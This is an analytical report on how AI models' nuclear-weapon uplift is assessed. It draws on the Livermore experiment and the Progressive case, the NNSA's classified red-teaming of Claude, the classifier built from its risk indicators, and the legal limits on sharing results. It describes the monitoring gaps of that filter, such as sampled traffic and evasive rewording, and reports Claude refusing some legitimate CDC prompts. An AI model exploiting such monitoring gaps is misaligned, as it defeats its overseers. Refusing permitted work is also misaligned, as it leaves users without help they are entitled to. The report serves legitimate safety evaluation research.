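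The physicists also picked up a few hints from working inside a weapons laboratory, and they kept a list of them. Once, a secretary rushed to collect seminar notices that someone had sent out before the laboratory had declassified them, and the physicists concluded that the subject was important to the laboratory. But some of the rules probably slowed them down. They couldn't discuss their ideas with other scientists, and they spent a lot of time wording requests. Early on, they put off some questions because they didn't want to look foolish.

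### Could the designers tell that it would work?

By December 1965 the team had a complete design and saw no good reason to change any of its specifications. They then began calculations that they expected to finish in a month or two. The work took far longer and brought them to what they called "a completely new level of understanding", which they needed to assess the earlier design properly. They admitted that they would have submitted the earlier design if they had known how long the rest of the work would take.

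For a while, three able physicists had a finished bomb design but lacked the knowledge to judge it, and they didn't realise how much they were missing. An uncleared grader could be in the same position. The physicists' later assessment of their first attempt is still secret, so outsiders don't know whether the design would have worked.

A year later, the designers believed their final design was credible without a test, but they saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without one. F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, two Livermore physicists who reviewed the final design, called confidence in the expected yield "unwarranted". Their calculations, which used programs the designers didn't have, also disagreed with two of the designers' numbers.

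The laboratory nevertheless counted the experiment a success. In April 1967, it staged a hypothetical test of the bomb and gave the designers a party with a cake inscribed "Welcome to the Club". According to the National Security Archive, Frank told the designers after their final briefing at Livermore, in the summer of 1968, that the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima. According to the 1967 report, however, they received the test results at the end of the experiment. Both accounts may be correct if the first results were incomplete. In either case, the designers relied on the laboratory to confirm that they were right.

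Both sides of the dispute can use this result. The uncleared physicists and the laboratory agreed that the bomb would work, which suggests that open knowledge can be enough for a broad judgement about a design. They disagreed about particular numbers, which supports the argument that detailed grading requires classified knowledge. Outsiders' main reason to trust the designers' confidence is that cleared experts endorsed it, but those experts had not seen the bomb tested either.

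### What the censors removed

The Energy Department has released both reports with large parts blacked out. In the 1967 report, censors removed the main conclusions, most of the design and the entire bibliography. An outsider therefore can't tell which public sources were good enough to build on, or how much the designers' two disputed numbers differed from the laboratory's.

The 1969 report lists 97 questions about the experiment, many of them from officials who attended briefings. Censors blacked out most of the questions and nearly all of the answers. One surviving question is whether the physicists had found any document particularly misleading. The censors removed the answer, which would help show how well uncleared readers can tell good public sources from bad ones.

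The greatest loss from the cuts to the 1969 report may be Selden's epilogue, almost none of which is public. After the experiment he joined Livermore's fission weapon design group, and almost half a year later he described how the experiment looked from there. He could judge the same design first without the secrets and then with them, which is very close to the comparison needed to settle the dispute. The Archive has appealed the cuts, partly because the department may have withheld information it had already released.

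Frank told audiences at the time that only two facts about the experiment were unclassified: it had used only unclassified sources, and it had succeeded.

### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1978, Howard Morland, a freelance writer who had taken five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry, began to figure out how a hydrogen bomb works, using public documents, visits to weapons plants and interviews with government employees. On 27 February 1979, Samuel Day, the managing editor of *The Progressive*, sent Morland's article to the Energy Department and asked officials to verify its technical accuracy.

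According to Judge Warren (1979) in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, the department's general counsel phoned the editors two days later to say that the article contained Restricted Data and that publishing it would help other nations. The next day an assistant secretary offered to help rewrite the secret parts. The magazine decided to publish the article as it was, and the government sued on 8 March.

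The editors had asked for a grade, and the government in effect gave them one by going to court. Officials never said the article was correct, but a government is unlikely to sue over a bomb design that it believes is useless. Judge Warren's public findings were more explicit. He found that public sources suggested several possible designs, but that none gave a "correct description" of the type used in American weapons. He called Morland's account more comprehensive, accurate and detailed than anything published before. From these findings, someone choosing between several published ideas could learn which one to pursue.

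In April 1979, scientists at Argonne National Laboratory complained in a letter to Senator John Glenn that the government had tacitly confirmed Morland's design, and that nobody could have established that it was correct from unclassified information alone. The Energy Department classified the letter, but a student newspaper in Berkeley printed it.

Chuck Hansen, a programmer who collected weapons information as a hobby, had started a contest to be won by the first person whose hydrogen bomb design the department classified. This was a poor way to grade designs, since a design can be Restricted Data even if it wouldn't work. A sworn statement that publication would help other countries is much stronger evidence.

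### What the scientists swore

Most of *The Progressive*'s scientific witnesses had no direct knowledge of weapon design, and they played down how much Morland had achieved. Theodore Postol, who worked at Argonne, said that any competent physicist could derive the information from an encyclopedia article by Edward Teller. Another witness, an editorial board member of the journal *Nuclear Fusion*, said that working out the basic principles required only "an unexceptional knowledge of physics" and public information. *The United States vs. The Progressive* collects extracts from both sides' affidavits.

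Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate and the government's leading scientific witness, swore that the article's concepts were not in the public literature and that he did not believe scientists outside the government's weapons programmes knew them.

The two sides may have been talking about different tasks. A physicist can see how a finished design follows from published physics, but might not have been able to pick it out from the alternatives beforehand. George Rathjens, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had for years challenged his graduate students to produce a workable hydrogen bomb design, and none had succeeded. Warren gave an older example from the late 1930s, when French physicists left part of the nuclear chain reaction out of an equation. No other physicist noticed for about a year, though some of the best in the field had the work in front of them.

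Experts with access to secrets also disagreed. Ray Kidder, a Livermore weapon designer who had evaluated the thermonuclear devices in a 1962 test series, argued against the government on the magazine's behalf. Warren considered appointing a neutral panel of experts to assess the danger, but decided it would "merely proliferate the opinions of experts" on both sides.

Warren thought the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, because a hydrogen bomb requires a large industry and many skilled people. Morland likewise called building such a bomb in a suburban garage from instructions "quite impossible". Warren did think the article might let a medium-sized country avoid some "blind alleys", but he had no measurement of that uplift to a state. He granted the injunction because he thought a mistake in the magazine's favour could be far worse than one in the government's.

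### Why the case settled so little

The government abandoned its case as pointless after other people published similar information. Hansen had set out his own deductions in a letter to Senator Charles Percy, which a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed on 16 September. On 1 October, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit issued a one-word order, "Dismissed", in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979). The Progressive ran the article in November. No appeal court decided whether Warren had been right about the law or the danger.

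It is also unclear how far the writers relied on open sources. *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks* (Babcock and O'Toole, 1979) reported that officials believed sympathetic laboratory scientists had helped the writers, who insisted they had used only public information. Even if nobody leaked deliberately, Morland had talked to government employees in person, which the Livermore rules prohibited for good reason.

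A month after the article appeared, Morland published a correction that drew on information he had gathered during the lawsuit, including Hansen's letter and a Livermore report that the government had declassified by mistake. Morland, who had little training in physics, had got close enough to the truth to alarm the government, but he needed outside information to improve on his first version.

### How far the evidence goes

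Livermore ran the experiment with one team. At the usual 95% confidence level, one success in one attempt is compatible with a true success rate as low as 5%. Failures also attract less attention than successes, so the well-known cases probably make the task look easier than it is. The participants at Livermore were excellent physicists, so their result is weak evidence about what novices could do. They and Morland produced only documents and had none of the scarce material that a weapon needs.

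Both cases also involve people trying to describe a weapon, whereas an AI assessment needs people to grade someone else's description. Grading may be easier, because recognising a good idea is often easier than having one. But the Livermore team could choose an approach they understood and study it for years, while a grader may have an afternoon to judge whatever approach appears in a model's output.

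Neither case involved AI, and even without AI a modern team would have much more literature and computing power. The Livermore physicists thought a major part of their problem was coming up with the right questions. Warren made a similar point about Morland, who had to ask the right questions or make the right guesses. Livermore's staff would not volunteer questions or guesses, but a language model often does. This is a reason to doubt assessments that only put a list of expert questions to a model. By writing the list, the tester has already done work that a real user might be unable to do, so good answers may overstate the help that user would get. The test would also miss the help a model gives by telling users what to ask next.

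### A direct comparison of graders

A modern experiment could test whether assessing uplift requires classified knowledge. Cleared and uncleared experts would grade the same model outputs without seeing each other's marks, and the researchers would measure how often the two groups agreed. The outputs should cover several subjects, such as radiation doses, theft of material and weapon design, because classified knowledge is likely to matter more in some than in others. Graders should mark accuracy and danger separately and state how confident they are in each mark.

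The comparison needs at least two cleared graders, so that researchers can measure how well people with access agree with each other. In the hypothetical example from the argument for cleared experts, the uncleared grader recognised 80% of correct answers and caught 60% of wrong ones, while the cleared grader was right 95% of the time. If 30% of the answers are correct and the graders make their mistakes independently, two such cleared graders would have a kappa of about 0.78. A cleared and an uncleared grader would have a kappa of only about 0.30, and that gap would be good evidence that access matters.

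But if the cleared graders were right only 80% of the time, their kappa with each other would be about 0.32. A similar kappa for the uncleared grader would then reflect the difficulty of the questions more than the lack of classified knowledge. To find out who is right when the graders disagree, the researchers should include some answers that the laboratories can check against measurements from past nuclear tests.

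With 200 answers, 60 of them correct, the researchers could estimate the uncleared grader's accuracy to within about 10 percentage points on correct answers and about 8 on wrong ones. That is enough to detect a large disadvantage on the whole set, but comparing subjects would require more answers.

Differences in skill could easily distort the result. If the cleared graders are veteran weapon designers and the uncleared ones are university physicists, a difference in their grades might reflect experience rather than access to classified information. Livermore's arrangement suggests a solution, which is to recruit physicists who have just received clearances but have not yet seen any classified weapons information. They would grade one set of answers, spend some months learning the classified material, and then grade a second set of similar difficulty. Another group would grade both sets before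 getting access, to show how much people improve through practice alone. This would measure the effect of gaining access, which Selden experienced firsthand. The graders would also have legal permission to handle whatever the model produced.

The researchers should also check whether the disagreements change any decisions. Cleared and uncleared graders might differ on a third of the answers and still agree on which models need stronger safeguards. In that case, developers could rely on uncleared graders for the decision and consult cleared ones about particular answers. If uncleared graders repeatedly passed models that cleared graders considered dangerous, the case for requiring clearances would be much stronger.

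## What nuclear tests of AI models have shown so far

OpenAI has tested its models with unclassified questions and published its conclusions. The NNSA has tested Anthropic's Claude models in a classified setting and kept the results secret, although Anthropic has described some of the work and released figures for a filter that came out of it. Nobody has published a study comparing how graders with and without security clearances mark the same AI answers to nuclear questions.

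### OpenAI's unclassified tests

In December 2024, OpenAI released the system card for its o1 model, a report on how the company had tested the model. OpenAI had given o1 sets of questions on nuclear and radiological subjects and concluded that it could not meaningfully help anyone develop a nuclear or radiological weapon. The company also said that it could not fully assess some critical steps in building a weapon without classified information, and that a comprehensive evaluation would require working with the Energy Department.

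OpenAI's conclusion is broader than the tests behind it. Suppose building a weapon takes ten steps, and a tester without classified information can examine six of them. If a novice can't complete one of those six even with the model's help, the novice will fail, however much the model helps with the other four. OpenAI's conclusion could therefore be sound for novices despite the untested steps. But a state programme whose engineers can already manage the six steps needs help only with the other four, and OpenAI had no evidence about those.

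OpenAI has since lowered the priority of nuclear and radiological risk, moving it from a formally tracked category to a "research category" when it revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Google's safety framework of the same year kept all four CBRN fields under one heading. A single assessment of all four can hide differences like those that Gupta and colleagues found. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 lists no nuclear category.

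### The NNSA's tests of Claude

Anthropic used an existing partnership with Amazon's cloud business to prepare Claude for government use. Axios reported that the NNSA's pilot moved from Claude 3 Sonnet to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and was due to run until February 2025. Anthropic planned to share its findings with scientific laboratories and other organisations so they could do their own testing.

In the system card for its Claude 4 models, released in May 2025, Anthropic said it ran no nuclear tests of its own and relied on the NNSA's. Anthropic does not publish the results. To protect nuclear secrets, the NNSA gives the company only general measures and guidance, so Anthropic apparently doesn't see the graded answers. If the NNSA graded an answer wrongly, Anthropic's staff, who know the model best, would have little chance of noticing.

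Several findings would fit this record. The NNSA may have found that Claude knew little about weapons, that it knew a lot but nothing that would help a bomb-maker, or that it gave dangerous answers, which Anthropic then dealt with. Anthropic's later decision to build a filter does not show which of these the NNSA found, because a developer might build one as a precaution against what its next model could do.

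Anthropic has a Top Secret facility clearance, which lets it support classified projects. A Defense Department agency granted the clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in a lawsuit between the company and the government. But Restricted Data has separate access rules, and no public evidence shows that the company's staff have seen the NNSA's questions.

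### How the indicator list became a filter

The most concrete public product of the testing is a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into categories much as a spam filter sorts email. Anthropic described in August 2025 how it and the NNSA had made it:

1. NNSA staff red-teamed Claude models for a year in a secure environment.
2. Drawing on that experience, they wrote the nuclear risk indicators.
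3. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier that could label conversations as they happened.
4. The company ran the classifier on artificial prompts based on the NNSA's examples, some concerning and some harmless.
5. The NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the expected labels. Anthropic made changes in response, and the two repeated the cycle.

Anthropic found the technical work easier than sharing information between a security agency and a private company. Cleared experts had to write the list once and check some labels, but did not have to read Claude's daily traffic.

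It is unclear how much the list depends on classified knowledge. A physicist without a clearance could also list signs that someone is trying to build a bomb, and many would probably match the NNSA's. Researchers could test this by having an uncleared team write its own list, building a second classifier from it, and running both classifiers on the NNSA's prompts. If the second did about as well, the clearances would have added little to this task. Outsiders can't make this comparison because the NNSA's list is controlled.

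A spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool (*Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*). That may be true of companies that run their models on their own servers, but a filter offers little protection when a model's weights can be downloaded.

### What the test figures allow

Anthropic reported that, in a preliminary test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. FedScoop put the number of artificial prompts at more than 300. Anthropic did not publish separate counts of harmful and harmless prompts, but readers can estimate them from these figures.

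Every mistake was a harmful prompt that the classifier missed. If *h* is the share of prompts that were harmful, then:

share of all prompts misjudged = *h* × share of harmful prompts missed

0.038 = *h* × 0.052, so *h* ≈ 0.73

About 73% of the prompts were therefore harmful. A test with 231 harmful prompts and 85 harmless ones, in which 12 of the harmful prompts were missed, would produce all three published percentages. The real counts may differ somewhat, and the calculation assumes the percentages come from a single run on the whole set.

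The classifier raised no false alarms, but the test included only about 85 harmless prompts, so the true false-alarm rate on prompts of that kind could still be as high as about 3.5% (at 95% confidence). The test is therefore too small to support Anthropic's suggestion that the classifier would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions. The detection rate is also uncertain, and probably lies between 91% and 97%.

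Anthropic refined the classifier after each round of comments from the NNSA, but it does not say whether the final test used new prompts. If the test reused prompts that had guided earlier changes, the scores would probably be better than on new ones.

False positives and false negatives are easy to confuse. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* first reported that the tool had mislabelled harmless conversations as harmful, and was later corrected. The 5.2% were harmful conversations that the tool let through.

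The NNSA checked whether prompts carried the right label, which is much easier than checking weapon physics. The test did not measure uplift, and the 96.2% figure does not show how often cleared experts would grade a technical answer correctly.

### When harmful conversations are rare

Nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were harmful, whereas almost everybody who asks Claude about nuclear subjects has an innocent reason. A flag is therefore weaker evidence of harm in real use than in the test. Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 out of a million conversations with Claude about nuclear subjects are harmful. The classifier would catch about 95 of those. The number of false alarms would depend on the false-positive rate, which the test could not measure precisely.

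| True false-alarm rate | Harmless conversations flagged | Share of flags that are really harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | About 35,000 | 0.3% |
| 1% | About 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | About 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | About 100 | 49% |

The results of Anthropic's test are consistent with every row of this table. In the top row, a reviewer would read several hundred harmless conversations for each harmful one, while in the bottom row about half the flags would be worth pursuing. To show that the false-alarm rate was no higher than 0.1%, the company would need to test about 3,000 harmless prompts without a false alarm, and for 0.01% it would need about 30,000. Harmless conversations about nuclear subjects are easy to generate and contain no secrets, so a developer could run most of this test without the NNSA.

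Overall accuracy is a poor measure of a filter in these conditions. A filter that never flagged anything would have been right on about 27% of the test prompts, but on 99.99% of the million conversations in the example.

A second check can remove most false alarms. Suppose the false-alarm rate is 1%, and a closer review of each flagged conversation clears 99% of the harmless ones and keeps 90% of the harmful ones. That would leave about 100 harmless conversations and 85 harmful ones, few enough for people to read. However, the review would also wrongly clear nine or ten harmful conversations that the classifier had caught.

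A filter can also flag only the conversations it checks, and in August 2025 Anthropic was monitoring only a percentage of Claude's traffic, which it did not publish. If it had monitored one conversation in ten, chosen at random, the filter would have had about a 9.5% chance of catching any particular harmful conversation and about an 86% chance of catching at least one of 20 by the same user. The 86% figure holds only if the filter's errors are independent, but a user who found wording that it missed could keep using it.

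### False flags in real use

Anthropic found real conversations more complicated and surprising than its artificial ones. After events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons, the classifier flagged some conversations in which people were only discussing the news. The false-alarm rate in real use was therefore above zero, a possibility the small test could not rule out.

The company's second check caught these mistakes. It uses hierarchical summarisation, which reviews several flagged conversations together, and the extra context made it clear that people were discussing current events. Anthropic did not publish how many conversations it had flagged wrongly, how many the summaries cleared, or whether they also cleared any harmful ones, so outsiders can't put real numbers into the calculation above.

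News of this kind can lower the share of flagged conversations that are harmful, even if the filter's accuracy doesn't change. If a war produced ten times as many harmless nuclear conversations and the number of harmful ones stayed the same, that share would fall to roughly a tenth of its old value in most of the cases in the table. A test run in a quiet month would therefore overstate the share to expect during such a war.

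The best public sign that the classifier catches real attempts came from Anthropic's own red-teamers. During routine testing, some of them sent Claude deliberately worrying prompts without knowing the classifier was running, and it flagged those prompts. This was a fairer test than the artificial prompts because the red-teamers had not written theirs with the classifier in mind. Anthropic did not report how many prompts they sent or whether the classifier missed any. Professional testers may also write more blatant requests than someone trying to avoid detection.

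False alarms do more harm if a company blocks conversations automatically. In a ruling, Judge Rita Lin described how the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a US public health agency, found in 2025 that the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Nothing in the ruling connects the refusals to the nuclear classifier, but a reactor engineer or a student could easily run into a similar problem and would not have a government agency's help in getting it fixed.

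### Khlaaf's criticisms

In a 2025 interview with *Wired*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of AI companies, doubted that the NNSA's tests could support such a filter. She argued that if nobody had trained Claude on sensitive nuclear material, a reassuring result would not show that the agency's questions were thorough, because the model might have had nothing sensitive to reveal. A classifier built on such an inconclusive result would be a weak safeguard.

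Khlaaf is right about what a negative result can establish. To check its red team's methods, the NNSA could train a copy of a model on known sensitive documents inside a secure facility and see whether the team could extract the information. Nothing in the public record shows whether it has tried this.

The criticism is weaker against the classifier, because a filter for questions can recognise what a user is after even if the model doesn't know the answer. The indicators may draw on the NNSA's experience of people who seek weapons as well as on what Claude produced. But the list of indicators is controlled, so outsiders can't check where its contents came from, and Khlaaf's doubt about its quality is hard to answer in public.

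She also objected to giving lightly regulated private companies access to very sensitive government information. The objection hardly applies to the indicators, which the NNSA wrote to be shared, but it would be much stronger against a programme that gave developers the transcripts and grades.

### The order to stop using Claude

The NNSA's work with Anthropic continued after the change of president but then ran into an unrelated dispute between the company and the Defense Department. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology immediately. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers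 who might endanger national security systems.

Nuclear agencies soon acted on the order. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the NNSA told its teams to "pause work" that it funded if they were using Anthropic's models, and sent the company stop-work orders. On 28 February, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to authorise a Claude model. A week later, an NNSA spokesperson said the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*).

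The court did not mention the red-teaming by name, but NNSA staff can't test Claude without using it, so the instruction to pause seems to have covered the tests too. The label was unrelated to nuclear uplift, and nobody in the dispute accused Claude of helping people build bombs. Judge Lin noted that the government had conceded Anthropic's technology was no riskier to national security than any other AI model whose inner workings people can't inspect.

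The ban did not last long in its original form. On 26 March, Lin barred the agencies from carrying out the President's directive in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026), but delayed the injunction by seven days. Associated Press' *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle* (2026) reported in April that the government had told the court it was clearing the way for its employees and contractors to keep using Claude.

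On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the President's directive was retaliation for the company's public statements, and that the Energy Department and several other agencies had acted unlawfully in carrying it out. The ruling does not require the NNSA to work with Anthropic, because agencies may still end their contracts for lawful reasons.

A different court reached the opposite conclusion about the military. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to uphold a separate Pentagon designation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The designation, based on a 2018 law, bars the military and its contractors from using Claude. The majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on regulation.

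The appeals court's decision does not directly forbid the NNSA to test Claude, because the NNSA belongs to the Energy Department. The decision could still hinder testing if a contractor that runs a weapons laboratory also works for the military. Both cases continue. *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (Wilczynski, Farrell and Hefter, 2026), a summary of the California case, lists the government's appeal as open in October. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Krumins and Ligon, 2026) reports that on 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the full Washington court.

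No public report shows whether the NNSA resumed its tests. Lin wrote in August that the government was discussing work with Anthropic on its new Mythos model "in an array of sensitive contexts". This suggests the two sides were talking again, but it is not evidence that anyone was testing the model's nuclear knowledge. The agency had never published its results, so outsiders could not have noticed the tests stopping. They learned of the pause only because Anthropic sued and the government had to hand over its records.

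### Relying on one tester

The interruption is a practical reason not to leave nuclear assessment to a single agency. Anthropic ran no nuclear tests of its own when it described its arrangements in 2025, so a company with similar arrangements would have no other tests to rely on if the NNSA stopped. Anthropic could keep running the classifier, because it already had the indicators, but it would lose the people who could judge whether they still suited a more capable model. An open test is much harder to interrupt, because a developer or a university can run it without the government's help.

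This does not show that open tests are good enough. If only cleared graders can judge certain answers, it would be better to protect their work from unrelated disputes, for example with a legal duty like the one in the proposed ATOMIC Act. Until then, the NNSA's testing depends on an agreement that either side can abandon.

The dispute also makes the results of secret tests harder to trust. The government tests Anthropic's models, buys them and has fought the company in court, and two courts have disagreed about whether it acted to punish criticism. Some people would suspect another punishment if the NNSA announced that a Claude model was dangerous, while others would suspect that the government wanted to buy the model if the NNSA called it safe. Either suspicion might be unfair to the scientists who did the grading, but they could not publish the evidence that would answer it.

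## What foreign governments and researchers can check

Americans who doubt the NNSA's assessment of a model can ask Congress to investigate. Other governments have no equivalent way to challenge it, although their citizens use the same models. Nine countries have nuclear weapons. If only cleared experts can judge nuclear uplift, the other 184 UN members have no qualified judges and must rely on someone else's assessment.

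Governments without nuclear weapons can check some subjects themselves. Germany and the Netherlands have no nuclear weapons, but Urenco enriches uranium in both countries, and a Dutch centrifuge engineer could probably grade a model's answers on enrichment better than most American warhead designers. Governments without nuclear weapons also know how they guard their own nuclear sites. They depend most on others for weapon design, where the law limits what a nuclear-armed state may tell them.

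### What the law lets the United States share

The broadest limit is Article I of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. The five nuclear-weapon states the treaty recognises (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone and "not in any way to assist" a state without nuclear weapons in making or acquiring them. The article does not mention information, but a good answer key on weapon design would be practical help. It also does not specify whether the helper has to intend the result, so a weapons state has reason to be careful even with a friendly government that doesn't want a bomb.

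The promise not to assist covers only states without nuclear weapons, so it doesn't stop the United States from giving answers to Britain. But the Arms Control Association's *UK, U.S. Seek Indefinite Extension of Nuclear Cooperation Pact* reports that seven British members of parliament asked for a debate in September 2024 because they believed extending the two countries' nuclear agreement broke the treaty.

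American law is more specific. Under the U.S. Code's *Policy of Commission*, officials may not exchange Restricted Data with other nations except by the routes that Congress has listed. The list comes just after the U.S. Code's *Access to Restricted Data*, and each route needs a formal agreement with the other country:

1. **Civil cooperation.** The Energy Department may share data on reactors, safety and even the production of plutonium and enriched uranium, but nothing on the design or manufacture of weapons.
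2. **Defence planning.** The Defense Department may share data, including design information, with an ally or a regional defence organisation. The data must be necessary for purposes such as training or judging what potential enemies could do with nuclear weapons.
3. **Weapon design.** The Energy Department may exchange weapons data with an ally that has already made "substantial progress" in developing its own, if the exchange is necessary to improve that ally's weapons.
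4. **Control and verification.** Since 1994, the President has been able to authorise sharing for the control of nuclear material and weapons, the verification of a treaty, or international standards for classifying such data.

Congress wrote none of these routes with AI tests in mind, and they suit such tests poorly. The weapon design route is for helping an ally build better weapons, not for sharing the answer key to a language model test. The defence planning route could plausibly cover a hostile state that uses a model, but it is harder to apply to a terrorist group that has no weapon to employ.

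Britain's July 1958 agreement with the United States, reproduced in the United Nations Treaty Series as *Agreement for co-operation on the uses of atomic energy* (1959), closely follows the second and third routes. The two governments widened its wording in July 2024, agreeing that its defence purposes include support for "nuclear threat reduction capabilities" (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *Amendment to the Agreement*, 2024). Testing whether a model would help someone build a bomb seems to fall under that heading. The amendment took effect on 14 November 2024, according to East Carolina University Libraries' catalogue entry, *Agreement between the United States of America and the United Kingdom*.

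Three conditions would still restrict what Britain could do with American information. The 1958 text lets the recipient use what it receives only for defence plans in the two countries' mutual interest, unless they agree otherwise for civil uses. Testing a company's product before release does not clearly fall into either category. Under the 2024 text, Britain also can't pass American information to a third country unless Washington authorises it or has already given that country the same information. Before either side publishes anything that uses or derives from the other's information, both must review it. A British announcement that a model had failed a test would need American review if the graders had relied on an American answer key.

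The United States also has a 1959 agreement with Canada, which has no nuclear weapons. The preamble in the Government of Canada's *Co-operation on the Uses of Atomic Energy for Mutual Defense Purposes* (1959) closely follows the British one but omits the statement that both countries have made substantial progress in developing atomic weapons. The third route requires that progress, so Canada can't use it.

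The table shows what these rules seem to allow for three kinds of test material on weapon design. No court or government has published a ruling on any of the three.

| Recipient | Questions and answer key | Marked answers | Bare pass or fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Probably, for threat reduction | Probably, on the same terms | Yes, though publishing it may need both governments' review |
| An ally without nuclear weapons | Only what a defence purpose requires, and with the treaty's ban on assistance in the way | As for the answer key, since a mark confirms the answer | Probably |
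| Any other state | Only for control of weapons and materials, treaty verification or classification standards | As for the answer key | Probably |

A pass or fail result is the easiest to share because it contains so little information. The NNSA already gives Anthropic general measures and guidance based on its tests, and a foreign government could receive equally general results. The test has to be broad, however, because a "fail" on a single technical point could reveal as much as a written comment on it. A foreign government that receives only a pass, like the American public, doesn't know how thoroughly the agency tested the model.

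### Britain has both halves of a test

Outside the United States, Britain has the most obvious means to test American models itself. AWE, a public body owned by the Ministry of Defence, makes Britain's warheads and so has the weapons knowledge. Its chair wrote in the *Annual Report and Accounts* for the year to March 2025 that AWE was putting more emphasis on nuclear threat reduction and working on it with the Home Office. Britain also has the AI Security Institute, which has tested more than 30 advanced models since 2023 and knows how to draw out a model's capabilities.

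No public evidence shows that the UK's AI Security Institute and the Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE) have combined AI testing with nuclear weapons knowledge. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, lists its main areas of testing as cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, autonomy, loss of control, safeguards and effects on society, but not nuclear weapons. AWE does not appear to have said publicly that it tests AI models. Either could be testing models for nuclear risks in secret, and given the rules on publication, we would not expect them to disclose it.

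Responsibility is also split between departments. Kanishka Narayan (2026) told Parliament in January, in the written answer *Artificial Intelligence: Weapons of Mass Destruction*, that four departments manage CBRN risks and define the thresholds for harm: the Home Office, the Foreign Office, the Cabinet Office and the Ministry of Defence. The institute is part of Narayan's own technology department, which doesn't set thresholds in areas that other departments are responsible for. The minister gave chemical and biological weapons as an example of the institute's work. A nuclear test would therefore need the institute's testers, AWE's scientists and a threshold set by another department.

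It is also unclear what would happen after a bad result. Another member of parliament asked how the government could delay or block a model that the institute judged a serious CBRN risk. In an answer given the same day, Narayan pointed to laws on particular sectors, such as one that can keep risky suppliers out of public contracts, and to the institute's work with AI companies, but named no power to stop a release. The institute's influence depends heavily on those companies. They also decide whether it gets early access to models, which no country outside the United States has a right to. News Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the institute was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing in April, and that it released its findings six days after the announcement.

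### France and China have their own secrets

France and China could assess a model without American classified data, because both have designed and tested their own nuclear weapons. Either could write secret questions and grade the answers against its own records. The United States carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests, France about 210 and China about 45, so a French or Chinese grader would have to extrapolate more often when a model's answer was unfamiliar. A grader who disagreed with the Americans would not necessarily be wrong, since laboratories that solved the same problems separately may have learned different things. Comparing their grades would show how much the result depends on which country's records the grader used.

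Foreign governments would have more trouble getting access to the model. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI run their best models on their own servers. A French weapons laboratory that wanted to test one would have to send its secret questions to an American company, unless the company delivered a copy of the model to a secure French building or the two sides used a secure enclave. Both alternatives require the company's consent and possibly the US government's.

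A French verdict could be useful to the rest of the European Union, which has no other nuclear-armed member. France is also bound by Article I, so it would have to be as careful as the United States about what it told the other members. Some of them might prefer relying on France to relying on the United States, but they still couldn't check the grades.

The United States cannot share Restricted Data with China under the legal provisions that cover allies. The 1994 provision for control and verification is not limited to allies, but it requires the President to find that sharing the data would serve both countries' security interests without unreasonable risk. If the two countries first signed a treaty on AI and nuclear weapons, the United States could in principle use this provision to share some Restricted Data with China to verify the treaty.

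### The European Union's duty to assess

The European Union regulates nuclear uplift but has no way to grade the part of an assessment that involves secret information. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, requires developers who sign it to assess four risks for every model it covers, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk. They must define measurable levels of risk in terms of what a model can do. If such levels are unsuitable, developers may use different criteria, but only for risks outside these four.

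The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists "proxy evaluations for classified materials" among its examples of suitable tests. Developers must also send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model, with the results of every relevant test and at least five random samples of what the model was asked and how it replied. They may remove only what national security laws require, though for a classified American test that could be most of the material. A company in Anthropic's position may have nothing to remove, because the NNSA doesn't appear to give it the graded answers.

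OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* shows how one developer handles this. The document doubles as the company's public summary of its safety framework for the EU code. It has three CBRN levels:

- At the first, a model gives little advantage over public information, or minor help to experts.
- At the second, it gives a novice meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats.
- At the third, it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole engineering of a biological one without human help.

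Neither nuclear nor radiological weapons appear in any of the descriptions. OpenAI explains that the information needed to make a working nuclear weapon is classified and that there are large physical obstacles, such as getting the material. It concludes that nuclear weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside of a classified context" and promises to keep researching the threats and talking to national security officials.

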